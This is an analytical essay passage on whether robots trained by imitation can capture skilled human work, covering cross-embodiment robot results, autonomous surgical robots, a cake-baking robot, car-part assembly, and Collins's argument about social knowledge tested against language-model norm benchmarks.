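A robot can sometimes work out its own version of a movement. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Physical Intelligence trained on many tasks and several kinds of robot. Most of its demonstrations of folding laundry came from a pair of small, light arms. The developers then tested it on folding shirts with two UR5e arms, which are larger, heavier industrial arms that they found harder to control remotely. The training data included other tasks on these arms but no folding.

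π0.7 folded the shirt successfully in 80% of attempts. For comparison, ten people from the company's most experienced 2% of operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice, tried the same job by remote control. They too had plenty of experience with the smaller robot and had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. On a measure that gives credit for partly finished work, the people were slightly ahead, at 90.9% to 85.6%.

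π0.7 moved the larger UR5e arms differently from how operators had moved the small arms. Operators often tilted the small arms' gripper to hold the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the way those arms are mounted. To put a shirt in a bag, operators had used one small arm to hold the bag open and the other to put the shirt in. With only a single UR5e arm, which could reach higher, π0.7 picked up the shirt and dropped it in.

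Ai and colleagues found that performance improved when another network generated pictures of what the cameras should see a little later, such as the cloth gripped and half folded. These pictures specify a result instead of a movement, so the policy can reach it in whatever way suits the arms. They can also show things that Ai and colleagues say are hard to express in words alone, such as the look of a neatly folded T-shirt. In tests with earlier models, controlling the position of the gripper instead of the angles of the joints made no noticeable difference, even though a gripper's path has the same meaning on both robots.

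This is the best evidence so far that a robot's skill can transfer to another body without new demonstrations. But the transfer was between two pairs of robot arms, which differ less than a person's hand and a gripper. The human score also came from first attempts, and the operators would probably have improved with an hour's practice. Folding cloth is also a fairly easy test of force control, because a grip several newtons too strong might break an egg but wouldn't damage a shirt. The model had no sense of touch and used only camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.

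### Grippers and five-fingered hands

Giving robots human-like hands may seem the obvious way to close the gap in ability. In July 2026, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* announced a Google DeepMind model that can control both two-fingered grippers and a five-fingered hand with 22 independent joint movements. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the results by task.

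| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms with two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Collecting varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |
| Humanoid with 22-joint SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
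| Humanoid with Inspire hands | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking up from the floor | 45.7% |

eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a commentary on these results, contrasts the 89.6% for precise insertion with the 40% for sealing a bag and concludes that the extra joints led to worse results on fine work. The comparison can't bear that much weight, because the tasks and the robots' bodies both differ. A plastic bag bends and slides about in a way that a rigid part doesn't, and a two-fingered gripper might have done even worse with it. To find out whether the fingers are to blame, researchers would need to give both kinds of hand the same bag. Google DeepMind does acknowledge, in a caption that eesel AI quotes, that "multi-finger dexterous manipulation remains challenging".

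The light bulb is a better comparison, since the robot and the hand were the same. All the figures for the 22-joint hand are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts at each task. If so, the difference between 92% and 36% is far too large to be luck, though the difference between the two kinds of bag could easily be luck. Unscrewing a bulb takes little more than a grip and a turn. To screw one in, the robot has to line up the thread and keep the bulb straight while turning it. A person feels the thread catch, or feels it bind and backs off. The figures don't show whether the robot failed because it lacked that feeling or because its fingers moved clumsily.

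Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, published on 10 November 2026, introduced a successor with better dexterity and reliability. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Depending on the type of task, success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the earlier baseline in relative terms, so a rate of 40% would rise to between 52% and 80%. The robots also worked 20% to 30% faster.

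Some individual tasks improved much more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The July model had already managed 32% on a dustpan task, so the 0% for sweeping must come from a different set-up or baseline, and the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of a bin and put them into containers in the right order, with a 96% success rate. 凤凰网科技 notes that the company didn't disclose the number of attempts.

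In July, Parada described human-level dexterity as something the team was still working towards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the product page for the November model, already claims it for the 22-joint hands. The brush-and-dustpan result doesn't support that claim, since most adults would sweep up the rubbish nearly every time. But going from complete failure to 52% success between one model and the next is a big step, and all of these figures will probably be out of date soon.

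### An engineering problem or a matter of having the right body?

Collins considers the differences between a robot's body and a worker's an engineering problem, while Dreyfus's account of skill makes them much more serious.

Collins and Dreyfus argued in the 1990s about the role of the body, using the case of Madeleine, a patient the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She had been blind from birth, had cerebral palsy, and had learned about the world from people reading to her. Collins took her fluent conversation as proof that someone could learn a society's language with very little use of a body. Dreyfus answered that she still had a body with feelings, an inside and an outside, and that other people could move it around in the world.

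Sacks's account of Madeleine's hands is more relevant to manual skill. Her hands had normal sensation, but at 60 she couldn't use them because people had always done everything for her. Sacks asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach. One day she grew hungry and impatient, felt around and found a bagel. Within a year she was modelling heads in clay. Decades of listening hadn't given her any manual skill, but she gained it quickly once she began using her hands. This fits Dreyfus's emphasis on practice with one's own body, but it doesn't show that the body has to be human.

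The robot results support the same conclusion. π0.7 worked with the industrial arms without needing many new demonstrations, which would be unexpected if a skill belonged to one particular body. Parada reports that a smaller version of Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot, even one with a very different shape and sensors, using a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. According to Google DeepMind (2026), its success rate on one such robot rose from 6.7% to 53.3% as the hours of data per task increased, while the previous version never exceeded 6.7%. Such a large improvement between versions suggests that the obstacles are engineering problems, as Collins holds.

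Dreyfus's tradition has a better case about the form a skill takes. π0.7 had to grip the cloth differently because its arms were different, and the gripper drives a screw in one continuous turn, unlike the person's fingers. A follower of Dreyfus could say that these robots learned to produce the same result as the operators without acquiring their skill. That would be hard to refute, but it would also apply to an apprentice with small hands who has to hold the trowel differently from the master.

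The stronger version of Dreyfus's view would gain support if robots with touch as fine as a person's and plenty of practice still stopped improving at some delicate job. Nobody can run that test yet, because no robot hand has skin comparable to a human's. Meanwhile, engineers recording a plasterer have a practical reason to measure the force of the trowel on the wall as well as the hand's movements, because the required pressure is the same whether a person or a robot holds the trowel.

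## Results from skilled trades

Researchers mostly test robots on chores such as folding shirts, which almost any adult can do. These tests show how well a robot handles objects, but not whether it can learn a skill that took its teacher years to master. The best evidence about skilled work comes from surgery. Many hospitals already have robots that surgeons control by hand, so the instruments' movements are easy to record, and it is usually clear whether a clip has closed a duct.

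### Clipping and cutting around the gallbladder

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to close off and then cut two tubes, the duct that carries its bile and the artery that supplies its blood. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a surgical robot to do this part of the operation on pig gallbladders outside the body. The robot grips the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on one tube and cuts it, then does the same with the other. The procedure has 17 steps, including the returns to a starting position to reload or change tools.

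SRT-H consists of two networks. Every three seconds, the first takes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the surgical area, and produces an instruction in English. This is usually the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, but if something has gone wrong, it is a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The second network turns the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement.

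The correction doesn't specify how far to move the gripper. The robot learned the distance from recordings in which the demonstrators deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the instruments, and then recovered. The studies of apprentices suggested that recordings of mistakes being corrected would be especially useful, and Kim and colleagues found that their two-level design made the robot better at recovering. But the demonstrators staged these mistakes, so the recordings contain only the kinds of error that someone anticipated.

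The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders that it hadn't encountered in training. Eight successes in eight attempts are consistent with any true success rate above about 68%, but they are stronger evidence that the robot is reliable at each step. A robot that succeeded at each step 95% of the time would complete all 17 in 42% of operations, so it would be very unlikely to do so eight times in a row.

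This success depended on the robot correcting itself, which it did about six times per operation, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. The *SRT-H* (2025) project page shows the robot correcting its movement after the clip applier overshoots its target and, in another case, heads for both tubes at once. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the instruction network was 95% accurate in recognising whether a correction was needed, but chose the right one of 18 types only 70% of the time. A wrong choice does not necessarily ruin the operation, because another instruction follows three seconds later.

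Kim and colleagues also made a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon. The robot moved its instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly, but took nearly 41% longer. The researchers had modified the instruments to make the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same organs. The comparison therefore covers how they moved, but not whether the surgeon's clips would have held better.

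### Who taught the surgical robot?

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which makes the training data public, reports that two non-clinical research assistants recorded the demonstrations after a surgical resident had trained them. They produced over 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in total, using 34 gallbladders. DeepLearning.AI's summary incorrectly describes them as surgeons.

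To get many recordings from each organ, the assistants usually used clips that wouldn't lock and stopped before closing the scissors. They cut the tissue only in the last repetition. For the other recordings, a computer added the closing of the scissors afterwards. The robot therefore had thousands of examples of where to put its instruments but far fewer of how tissue responds to being cut.

Before the recordings began, other people had done a good deal of the surgical work by separating the tissue around the two tubes until both were clearly visible. This takes judgement in a real operation, because a surgeon who mistakes one duct for another can injure the patient badly. They also excluded about 10% of the organs for reasons such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. A third robot arm and a specially made rack held each organ in place, and a clamp stopped bile from leaking out.

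During the tests, people loaded clips and changed tools, as a nurse normally does for a surgeon. By the standard Collins and Ribeiro applied to the bread machine, this help shouldn't count against the robot, but preparing the tissue should.

The results support the claim that the robot can keep its place in a fixed sequence and correct small errors. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, went further, telling Reuters that the work was a move towards robots that "truly understand surgical procedures". But the researchers removed cases with branching arteries from the data, and in those cases a surgeon has to decide whether the plan still makes sense.

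### Appendix removal in live rabbits

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to remove the appendix from live rabbits, whose tissue bleeds and moves as they breathe, unlike a gallbladder on a rack. They also recorded surgeons using their ordinary hand-held instruments instead of a robot's remote controls. A small device, mounted on the shaft of each instrument outside the animal's body, measured the instrument's tilt, rotation and depth and how far its jaws were open.

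The training data were 849 recordings from four rabbits, totaling 135 minutes. The team then tested the policy in operations on four other rabbits. It completed three, controlling two robot arms for 15 to 34 seconds each time, including while cutting the tissue with an electric current. In the fourth, a safety limit on one arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could act, and the team finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week.

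In the rabbit experiment, a surgeon put the instruments in place beforehand and could take back control at any moment. The surgeon also pressed a key to select whether the policy approached the appendix, lifted it, approached the cutting site or cut. Yee and colleagues had trained another network to recognise these phases, but its predictions matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time with the endoscope used in the live operations. SRT-H's instruction network, by contrast, predicted the next step with 97% accuracy, though with a fixed camera and standard starting positions. The rabbit experiment is better evidence that a robot can copy a surgeon's movements than that it can recognise when to begin the next phase.

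Yee and colleagues also found that a timing error in the recordings could make a policy much worse. In an early version of the device, the depth readings arrived about a third of a second after the tilt readings. When they trained a policy without correcting for this delay, the share of simulated operations in which it lifted the appendix fell from 81% to 19%. Yet this policy was slightly better at predicting the surgeons' recorded movements. An engineer who judged the policies by their prediction error, which behaviour cloning minimises, would have chosen the wrong one.

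The engineers also had to leave the jaw opening out of the policy's inputs, because a policy that received it tended to learn to keep closing the jaws whenever they were already closed. A surgeon closes the jaws because the tissue is between them, but the previous position of the jaws predicts the next one so well that a policy can ignore the tissue. As with the plasterer and the clock, the recordings fit two explanations, but here the engineers could remove the misleading input.

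Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue must be trained on live tissue. Their evidence is incomplete. Starting with a policy trained on dead rabbits helped little once they had enough recordings from live ones, but they don't report trying the dead-rabbit policy on a live animal.

*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tests general-purpose imitation learning on a robot that does the surgical assistant's job of managing the thread while the surgeon stitches.

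*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controls the surgeon's view throughout whole operations on living subjects. Surgeons had a better view than with human assistants and found the work less demanding. But the system combines learned patterns of visual attention with explicit logic for choosing actions, so imitation accounts for only part of its success.

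### The Baumkuchen robot

To make Baumkuchen, a layered cake, a baker adds many thin layers of batter one at a time to a rotating spit in an oven. The right baking time varies with temperature and humidity, and bakers reportedly need several years to master it. The Straits Times' *AI-trained robots replicate confectioners' skills in Japan amid labour shortage* (2026) describes Theo, a robot that learned the job from skilled workers at Juchheim, a confectionery company in Kobe. Theo uses cameras and image sensors to find the best baking conditions, and can reportedly learn a new technique in a few days.

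Unlike the home bread machine, Theo responds to how the cake is baking, so it makes some of the adjustments that the bread machine left to people. Collins would expect a machine to manage adjustments of this kind because they are physical rather than social.

Baking Baumkuchen is also well suited to learning from camera images. The spit turns the cake for human bakers too, so a large part of their skill must be judging when a layer is done. If they judge mainly by colour, a camera can record that cue. It couldn't record what a plasterer feels when testing a wall with a fingertip.

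As with the bread machine, other people may contribute to the result. If Theo works well only with a particular batter, whoever developed that batter deserves part of the credit. Somebody also has to decide how brown the layers should be. Theo may have learned this from Juchheim's workers, but customers elsewhere may prefer a paler cake. It would then matter whether a café could change the setting itself or would need a skilled baker to retrain the robot.

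Juchheim has lent Theo to about 20 businesses and hopes to reach 100 by the end of the fiscal year. This suggests that Theo's cakes are good enough to sell, but not that they are as good as a master's. Japan had 2.31 job openings for every person seeking food service work in February 2026, about twice the average for all industries, so a café that can't find a baker may be choosing between Theo's Baumkuchen and none at all. The Straits Times gives no failure rate and mentions no tasting that compared Theo's cakes with those of the workers who taught it, so the claim that Theo reproduces their skill remains untested.

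The Straits Times also describes Tuna Scope, a system that grades tuna from smartphone pictures of the cut tail. People reportedly need at least ten years to learn to do this well. Like the retired plasterer who can still judge a wall, Tuna Scope can assess a product but not make it. A robot might use a similar system to check its own work if the system's grades agreed with those of experts.

### Assembling car parts

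The most detailed figures from a factory trade come from the carmaker BMW and the Swiss company mimic robotics. In *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*, Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026) began with about 40 jobs that people did by hand at car plants, then selected ones that suited the robots' reach, strength and dexterity. They collected 295.8 hours of recordings covering 31 tasks. Most came from teleoperation, but 76.8 hours came from people wearing a torso camera and gloves with wrist cameras. Chisari and colleagues call these people "human operators", so it is unclear whether they did the same jobs on a production line.

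The wearable recordings contain no robot actions, so the researchers used them only to train a video model to predict how a scene will change. They started with a model already trained on millions of hours of general video and trained it further on all their industrial recordings. They then used the teleoperated demonstrations to train a smaller network to turn the video model's internal predictions into robot movements.

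The researchers tested their system, FLUX-mimic, on four tasks using two robot arms with human-like hands. They compared it with π0.5 and a simpler policy trained separately for each task.

| Task | FLUX-mimic | Better of the two comparison policies |
|---|---|---|
| Mounting a control unit on a bracket | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Inserting a control unit into a fixture | 17 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Putting foam covers into slots | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
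| Fixing a cable in three clips | 11 of 18 | 10 of 18 |

FLUX-mimic was clearly ahead on the control units but not on the cable, which changes shape as the robot moves it. On a different robot with simple grippers, FLUX-mimic and π0.5 both averaged 60% on the two control-unit tasks. The researchers ran these tests in a separate area with uniform lighting, and didn't measure how often a trained worker would succeed.

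Another experiment varied the amount of teleoperated data for the foam covers. FLUX-mimic succeeded in 45% of 40 attempts after one hour of demonstrations, 77.5% after two hours and 95% after eight. The two-hour result (31 of 40) has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 88%.

The experiment shows that video can greatly reduce the need for demonstrations with recorded robot actions, which are expensive. It doesn't show that a factory robot can learn a new job in two hours, because the video model had already trained on footage of the same task, including teleoperated recordings. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows how much practice the system would need for a job that wasn't in its training footage.

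The experiment by Chisari and colleagues also doesn't show how much the robot learned from the people wearing cameras. Training the system to predict video as well as movements raised its success with the foam covers from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20. But both versions started from the same video model, which had already been trained on the footage from the wearable cameras. To measure how much that footage helped, the researchers would have to train another video model without it.

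MoveTheNeedle.news notes that a factory has to consider the time workers spend dealing with the robot's failures as well as the time they spend teaching it. If each failure with the foam covers took up one minute of a worker's time, the six extra hours of demonstrations that raised success from 77.5% to 95% would save as much time as they took after about 2,000 attempts. A factory that makes thousands of identical cars could recover that time quickly, while a workshop that makes 50 copies of a part would do better to accept more failures or do the job by hand.

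### Applying the four tests of capture

These cases differ too much to rank, but they can be compared using the four tests of whether a machine has captured a worker's knowledge.

| Case | Matches the worker in recorded conditions | Copes with the worker's variation | Repairs its own errors | Lets the skill be passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRT-H, gallbladder | 8 of 8 organs; slower than one surgeon | New organs, but not living tissue; training data excluded abnormal anatomy | Yes, about six times per operation | Produces instructions in words; no test with human learners |
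| Rabbit appendix | 3 of 4 operations; no comparison with a surgeon's results | Four new live animals, all on one day | Not measured | From surgeons' tools to robot arms; no test with human learners |
| Theo, Baumkuchen | No published comparison | Reported to adjust its baking; no figures | No figures | In use at about 20 businesses; no test with human learners |
| FLUX-mimic, car parts | 61% to 100% on four tasks; no comparison with a worker | Five or six arrangements of the parts per task | Not measured separately | Separate policies for two kinds of robot |

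SRT-H has the strongest result because it did well on new organs and corrected its own errors. Its instructions might also help a trainee follow the operation, but the trainee would still have to learn the movements by practising. The formula that Asada and Asari derived from a skilled worker's grinding remains the best example of passing on a skill to engineers.

None of the newer cases involves welding, plastering or joinery. The results come from tasks where cameras show most of what the robot needs, or where somebody has fixed the workpiece in position, but a plasterer relies more on touch and has to work on the wall as it is.

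### Missing tests

The most obvious missing test is a blind comparison by masters of the trade, and baumkuchen would be ideal for it. Juchheim could have Theo and the workers who taught it bake with the same batter on the same days, then ask experienced bakers which unlabelled slices they prefer and whether they would sell each one. Asking them only to guess which cake the robot made would not be enough, because they might recognise a robot's cake by its unusual evenness even if it were just as good.

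It would be harder to hide who did the work in a surgical comparison, but surgeons could inspect the clips and cuts afterwards without knowing who had made them. *EndoRSI* (2026) is a useful model for arranging the trials. In one part of the study, researchers tested several versions of a robot's policy for guiding an endoscope through three pig windpipes, alongside one experienced and one novice operator. Each policy or person made seven attempts per windpipe, in a mixed order so that changes in the tissue wouldn't consistently favour one of them. However, a single expert may be unusually good or bad, so a comparison with skilled tradespeople would need several experts.

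Researchers also need to test unusual materials. The gallbladders that Hansen and colleagues excluded would be a good place to start. A robot wouldn't have to operate on every one to do well, since a surgeon might also stop and ask for help, but it should recognise abnormal anatomy instead of clipping the wrong tube. A similar test for BMW's parts could include a foam cover from a faulty batch or a cable stiff from the cold.

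The skilled-trade results also don't include long unsupervised operation. The rabbit policy was in control for about 66 seconds in total across its three successful operations, and SRT-H stopped regularly for people to change its tools. Generalist's box-folding film is much longer, but folding boxes isn't a skilled trade. Some problems, such as a blade slowly going blunt, appear only after hours of work. A joiner notices the change and sharpens the blade, but the short recordings used to train a policy may not include any examples of it.

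### Are masters the best teachers?

The success of SRT-H suggests that an expert doesn't always need to demonstrate the task to the robot. The two research assistants who gave the demonstrations weren't surgeons, but a surgical resident had shown them what to do, and the task had clear steps. Once experts have decided which tubes to clip and where, someone else may be able to supply thousands of good demonstrations. This costs less than a surgeon's time, and a surgeon might not have the patience to repeat the same movement all day.

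Skill with the recording equipment matters as well. *SiMDex* (2026) reports that about half of the raw recordings it collected for industrial assembly were left out of the high-quality set. Most of the rejected recordings came from early sessions, when the operators were still learning to control the robot and often made mistakes or stopped. In simulated and real robot tasks, Mandlekar and colleagues (2021) found that policies generally learned more from good remote operators than from bad ones.

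These findings concern skill at operating a robot, not at a trade. A master joiner who has never used teleoperation may produce worse recordings than a student who has used it for months, even though the joiner knows more about joinery. Recording people with their own tools, as Yee and colleagues did, makes it more likely that differences between demonstrators reflect their knowledge of the work.

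Ordinary demonstrators may also be more consistent than masters, which makes behaviour cloning easier. Hansen and colleagues encouraged consistency by showing the assistants a guide line and boxes marking where the instruments should start and finish. A master who keeps adjusting to things the recordings don't capture could produce worse training data despite doing better work.

Masters probably have the greatest advantage when something is unusual or has gone wrong. An assistant can show how to recover from a missed grasp, but probably not what to do about a branching artery. A company with only a few hours of a master's time might do better to record the master handling difficult cases and repairs, and have other trained workers demonstrate the routine ones. The master could also check the results for faults the other workers can't see, because they can't teach a robot to avoid those.

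Nobody seems to have tested this division of labour directly, but the public gallbladder data would be a good place to start. Researchers could ask several surgeons to record the same steps with the same equipment, train one policy on their demonstrations and another on an equal number from the assistants, and test both on normal and abnormal organs. If the policies performed differently only on the abnormal organs, surgeons could leave most of the routine recording to other people.

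## Collective knowledge: judging what the situation calls for

A surgeon who finds a branching artery must decide what kind of case it is before deciding where to put the clips. Tradespeople make similar decisions every day, and many of these depend on what other people will accept as well as on anatomy or materials. Collins calls the knowledge behind such decisions "collective" and expects machines to lack some of it.

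### The argument from socialisation

Collins has developed this argument over several books and papers. It comes down to four premises:

1. The right action depends on what a situation counts as within some group.
2. Groups change their minds about this, and their past behaviour doesn't settle what they will say about the next case.
3. People learn to judge such cases by taking part in the group's life.
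4. A trained model doesn't take part.

He concludes that a model can't reliably judge as a member of the group would.

The first premise is easy to support with examples from manual work. The right repair for a rotten window sill depends on the customer. Similarly, an ugly but strong weld is good enough for a farmer's trailer at harvest time but not for a new garden gate. Whether a worker can depart from a drawing also depends on the situation. A joiner who finds that an alcove is 10 millimetres narrower than the drawing shows will probably trim the shelf and mention it later. A machinist who makes an aircraft part slightly too small needs written permission before anyone can use it, even if it would obviously fit.

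When to stop work for someone's safety also depends on the setting. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a safe robot should not use a dangerous cutting tool around people at all. That would be sensible in a family kitchen, but joiners use saws a few metres from each other all day. They carry on when a colleague walks past but stop when a customer's child does. A crude rule may still be good enough, because a robot that stops too often is usually just annoying, unless stopping is itself dangerous, for example when a colleague is holding the other end of a beam.

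The weak version of the second premise is that standards change. If a trailer hitch fails on a public road and hurts someone, local farmers may become stricter about welds that same week, before welders have changed anything a camera could record. The strong version is that even a complete record of past repairs doesn't determine how the next one should be judged. This may be true, but it applies to people too. Two experienced welders can disagree about an unfamiliar repair, and there may be no right answer until the trade has argued about it. It would be unfair to expect a machine to predict the outcome when experienced welders can't.

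The third premise is plausible as a description of how people learn. A welder hears about the failed hitch at the steel merchant's counter, and remembers being told off for a bad weld as an apprentice. But the conclusion doesn't follow unless taking part is the only way to learn. According to *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), a review of one of Collins's books, Collins makes this stronger claim and holds that observing society and processing data about it will never be enough. He argues from his own profession, in which sociologists who live among a group come to understand it better than those who watch from outside. This shows that taking part helps, but not that it is necessary. Baum once surveyed researchers in artificial general intelligence, and most thought that a machine would probably need no more than text or voice to communicate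 with people. Baum suspects that they were right but considers the question hard to settle.

Whether the fourth premise is true depends on the machine. A robot that folds boxes behind a safety barrier, and whose network never changes, takes no part in anyone's life. The case is less clear for a robot that gets complaints from customers and is retrained every month. It isn't embarrassed by the complaints, but its behaviour changes, which may be all the customers want.

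### How Collins's view has moved

Collins used to describe the obstacle as fundamental. In an undated interview with Richards for BCS, the British professional body for computing, he said that artificial intelligence is "not about building a brain, it's about building a society". He accepted for the sake of argument that the brain is a hierarchy of pattern recognisers, but said the top layer is in other people's heads. Someone from a society without cricket, for example, lacks the concept needed to recognise a cricket bat.

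He also offered readers a test sentence, "The trophy would not fit into the suitcase because it was too small". A person knows at once that "it" means the suitcase, but Google Translate chose the French pronoun for the trophy. Current language models handle such sentences easily, although nobody has embedded them in a society the way Collins had in mind.

By 2024 Collins had conceded that neural networks undergo "something much closer to human socialisation" than earlier programs did. He now divides human socialisation into three stages. In the primary stage, a small child learns to speak and picks up moral concepts at home. The secondary stage is school, which adds written language and some technical ideas. The tertiary stage is higher education or an apprenticeship, where people acquire a specialist language and skills. A language model learns from the internet, so Collins thinks it misses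 the primary stage and starts most of the way through the secondary one.

Collins thinks this matters because children learn what truth is from adults who call the same thing by the same name every time. The internet lacks that stability because it contains every possible opinion. Developers try to compensate afterwards by having people rate a model's answers, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation. He suggests that a machine might acquire a moral compass if it grew up in something like a family, and says the necessary speech and object recognition "no longer seem beyond the reach of future technology".

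If Collins is right, a robot could learn much of what welders say about good welding, because that belongs to the tertiary stage. It would be weaker at telling a farmer honestly that the trailer isn't worth mending. But he presents the link between naming things and truthfulness as speculation, and his evidence of what goes wrong comes from early versions of ChatGPT, which made up publications and attributed them to him. He also acknowledges that people correct their moral mistakes later in life, though he says they have a foundation to build on. It is unclear why a machine that got its foundation late would have to behave worse.

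A referee told Collins that the paper was out of date because a newer ChatGPT no longer made the mistakes about his books. Collins replied that critics need to know how developers fixed a problem, and that if critics turn out to be wrong, "we will all have learned something". This is reasonable, but it changes his position from a forecast that machines will always fail to a guide to where they may fail.

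### Expert talk that models don't hear

Collins has since put more weight on what experts say to each other in private. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) recall an earlier study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Although a physics professor had written the paper and one respondent called it professionally done, the physicists decided to ignore it, for reasons such as its style, the unfamiliar journal and an argument the field no longer took seriously. Physicists learn to make these judgements mostly by talking within small groups of experts that decide who gets in. Language models learn from what people write down, so they miss the talk in which experts settle new questions.

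Tradespeople have such conversations too. A joiner may know which merchant's timber warps and which building inspector never looks in the loft, and neither is likely to be in a textbook. Some of this talk may be easier to capture than physicists' conversations, since a head-mounted camera with a microphone records whatever people say on site. Collins and Thorne accept that models could soon learn from speech, but worry that this would bring in a lot of unreliable opinion. They also say that a listener first needs general training in the subject. A company that records its own joiners at least chooses whose speech the model learns from, but joiners who know they are being recorded will probably leave out sensitive information, such as what an inspector fails to check.

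Collins and Thorne altered a famous puzzle to show what happens when a model can't rely on written answers. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping wins the car two times out of three. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse, who might prefer a goat they can milk or eat to a car without petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should keep the original box, which has a goat in it two times out of three, or ask for the goat the host revealed.

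In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne posed this problem to 20 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and a version of Claude. All 20 advised swapping to get the car. Ten people who explained their answers all considered that the goat might now be worth more.

The two groups are not fully comparable. Fourteen people replied, and Collins and Thorne left out two who gave no explanation and two who disputed the solution to the original puzzle. Several of the models came from the same companies, so the 20 attempts were not all independent. Even so, the difference between ten out of 14 people and none out of 20 models is large.

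The result comes from models that are now obsolete. Asking newer models the same question would not settle the argument, because Collins and Thorne predicted that models would get it right within a year or two, once people had written about it. They explain an earlier improvement the same way. In 2023 ChatGPT recommended swapping even in a version of the Monty Hall problem where the boxes had glass doors, and later versions noticed that the contestant could see the car. But Collins also tried a version with solid doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and he and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". It seems unlikely that many people had written about that variation. A fair test of newer models would need unfamiliar questions each time.

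### Judging physical scenes

The opposing view is that text and video contain so much social behaviour that a model can absorb it without taking part. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) supports this. GPT-4.5 predicted how appropriate people would find the behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios, and its predictions explained 89% of the variation in people's average ratings. The model predicted the average better than individual people did. Developers can also retrain a model as opinions change, whereas a person who moves abroad may take years to adjust.

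Rating a described situation is easier than acting in a real one, because whoever wrote the description has already picked out what matters. EgoNormia instead uses video, with 1,853 questions about clips filmed from one person's point of view. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the person filming could keep a safe distance or help. The model has to choose the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it. People got both right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%.

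Rezaei and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the models' errors to faulty reasoning about norms and fewer than a quarter to misperceiving the scene. They removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the video, which makes the test harder for models than an ordinary sample of social situations. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since.

In a later experiment with 543 of these questions, *EgoGapBench* (2026) found that adding an option describing an action visible in the scene made models much less accurate. The models tended to choose that option, whereas adding a random action had no such effect. A robot holding a ladder on a building site should not start climbing because it sees a colleague climb, but copying what it sees won't teach it which part of the job is its own.

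Knowing a norm doesn't ensure that a model will act on it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 550 simulated tasks, such as crossing a road or fetching an object, without mentioning the norm that applied. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of attempts but followed the norm in only 24.7%. When the instruction stated the norm, they followed it in 63.8%. The researchers then tried other kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro.

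| What Gemini 3 Pro received besides the task | Kept the norm | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% | 77.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 24.5% | 83.6% |
| The broad type of norm, such as traffic rules | 43.5% | 78.9% |
| A description of the relevant objects and positions | 67.1% | 67.5% |
| The rule itself | 70.4% | 74.9% |

The description helped almost as much as the rule, although it didn't mention any norm. Gemini must therefore have already learned many of these norms but failed to detect that they applied to the scene. A robot with the same weakness could recite the rules about welding near flammable liquids and still strike an arc beside an open can of thinner.

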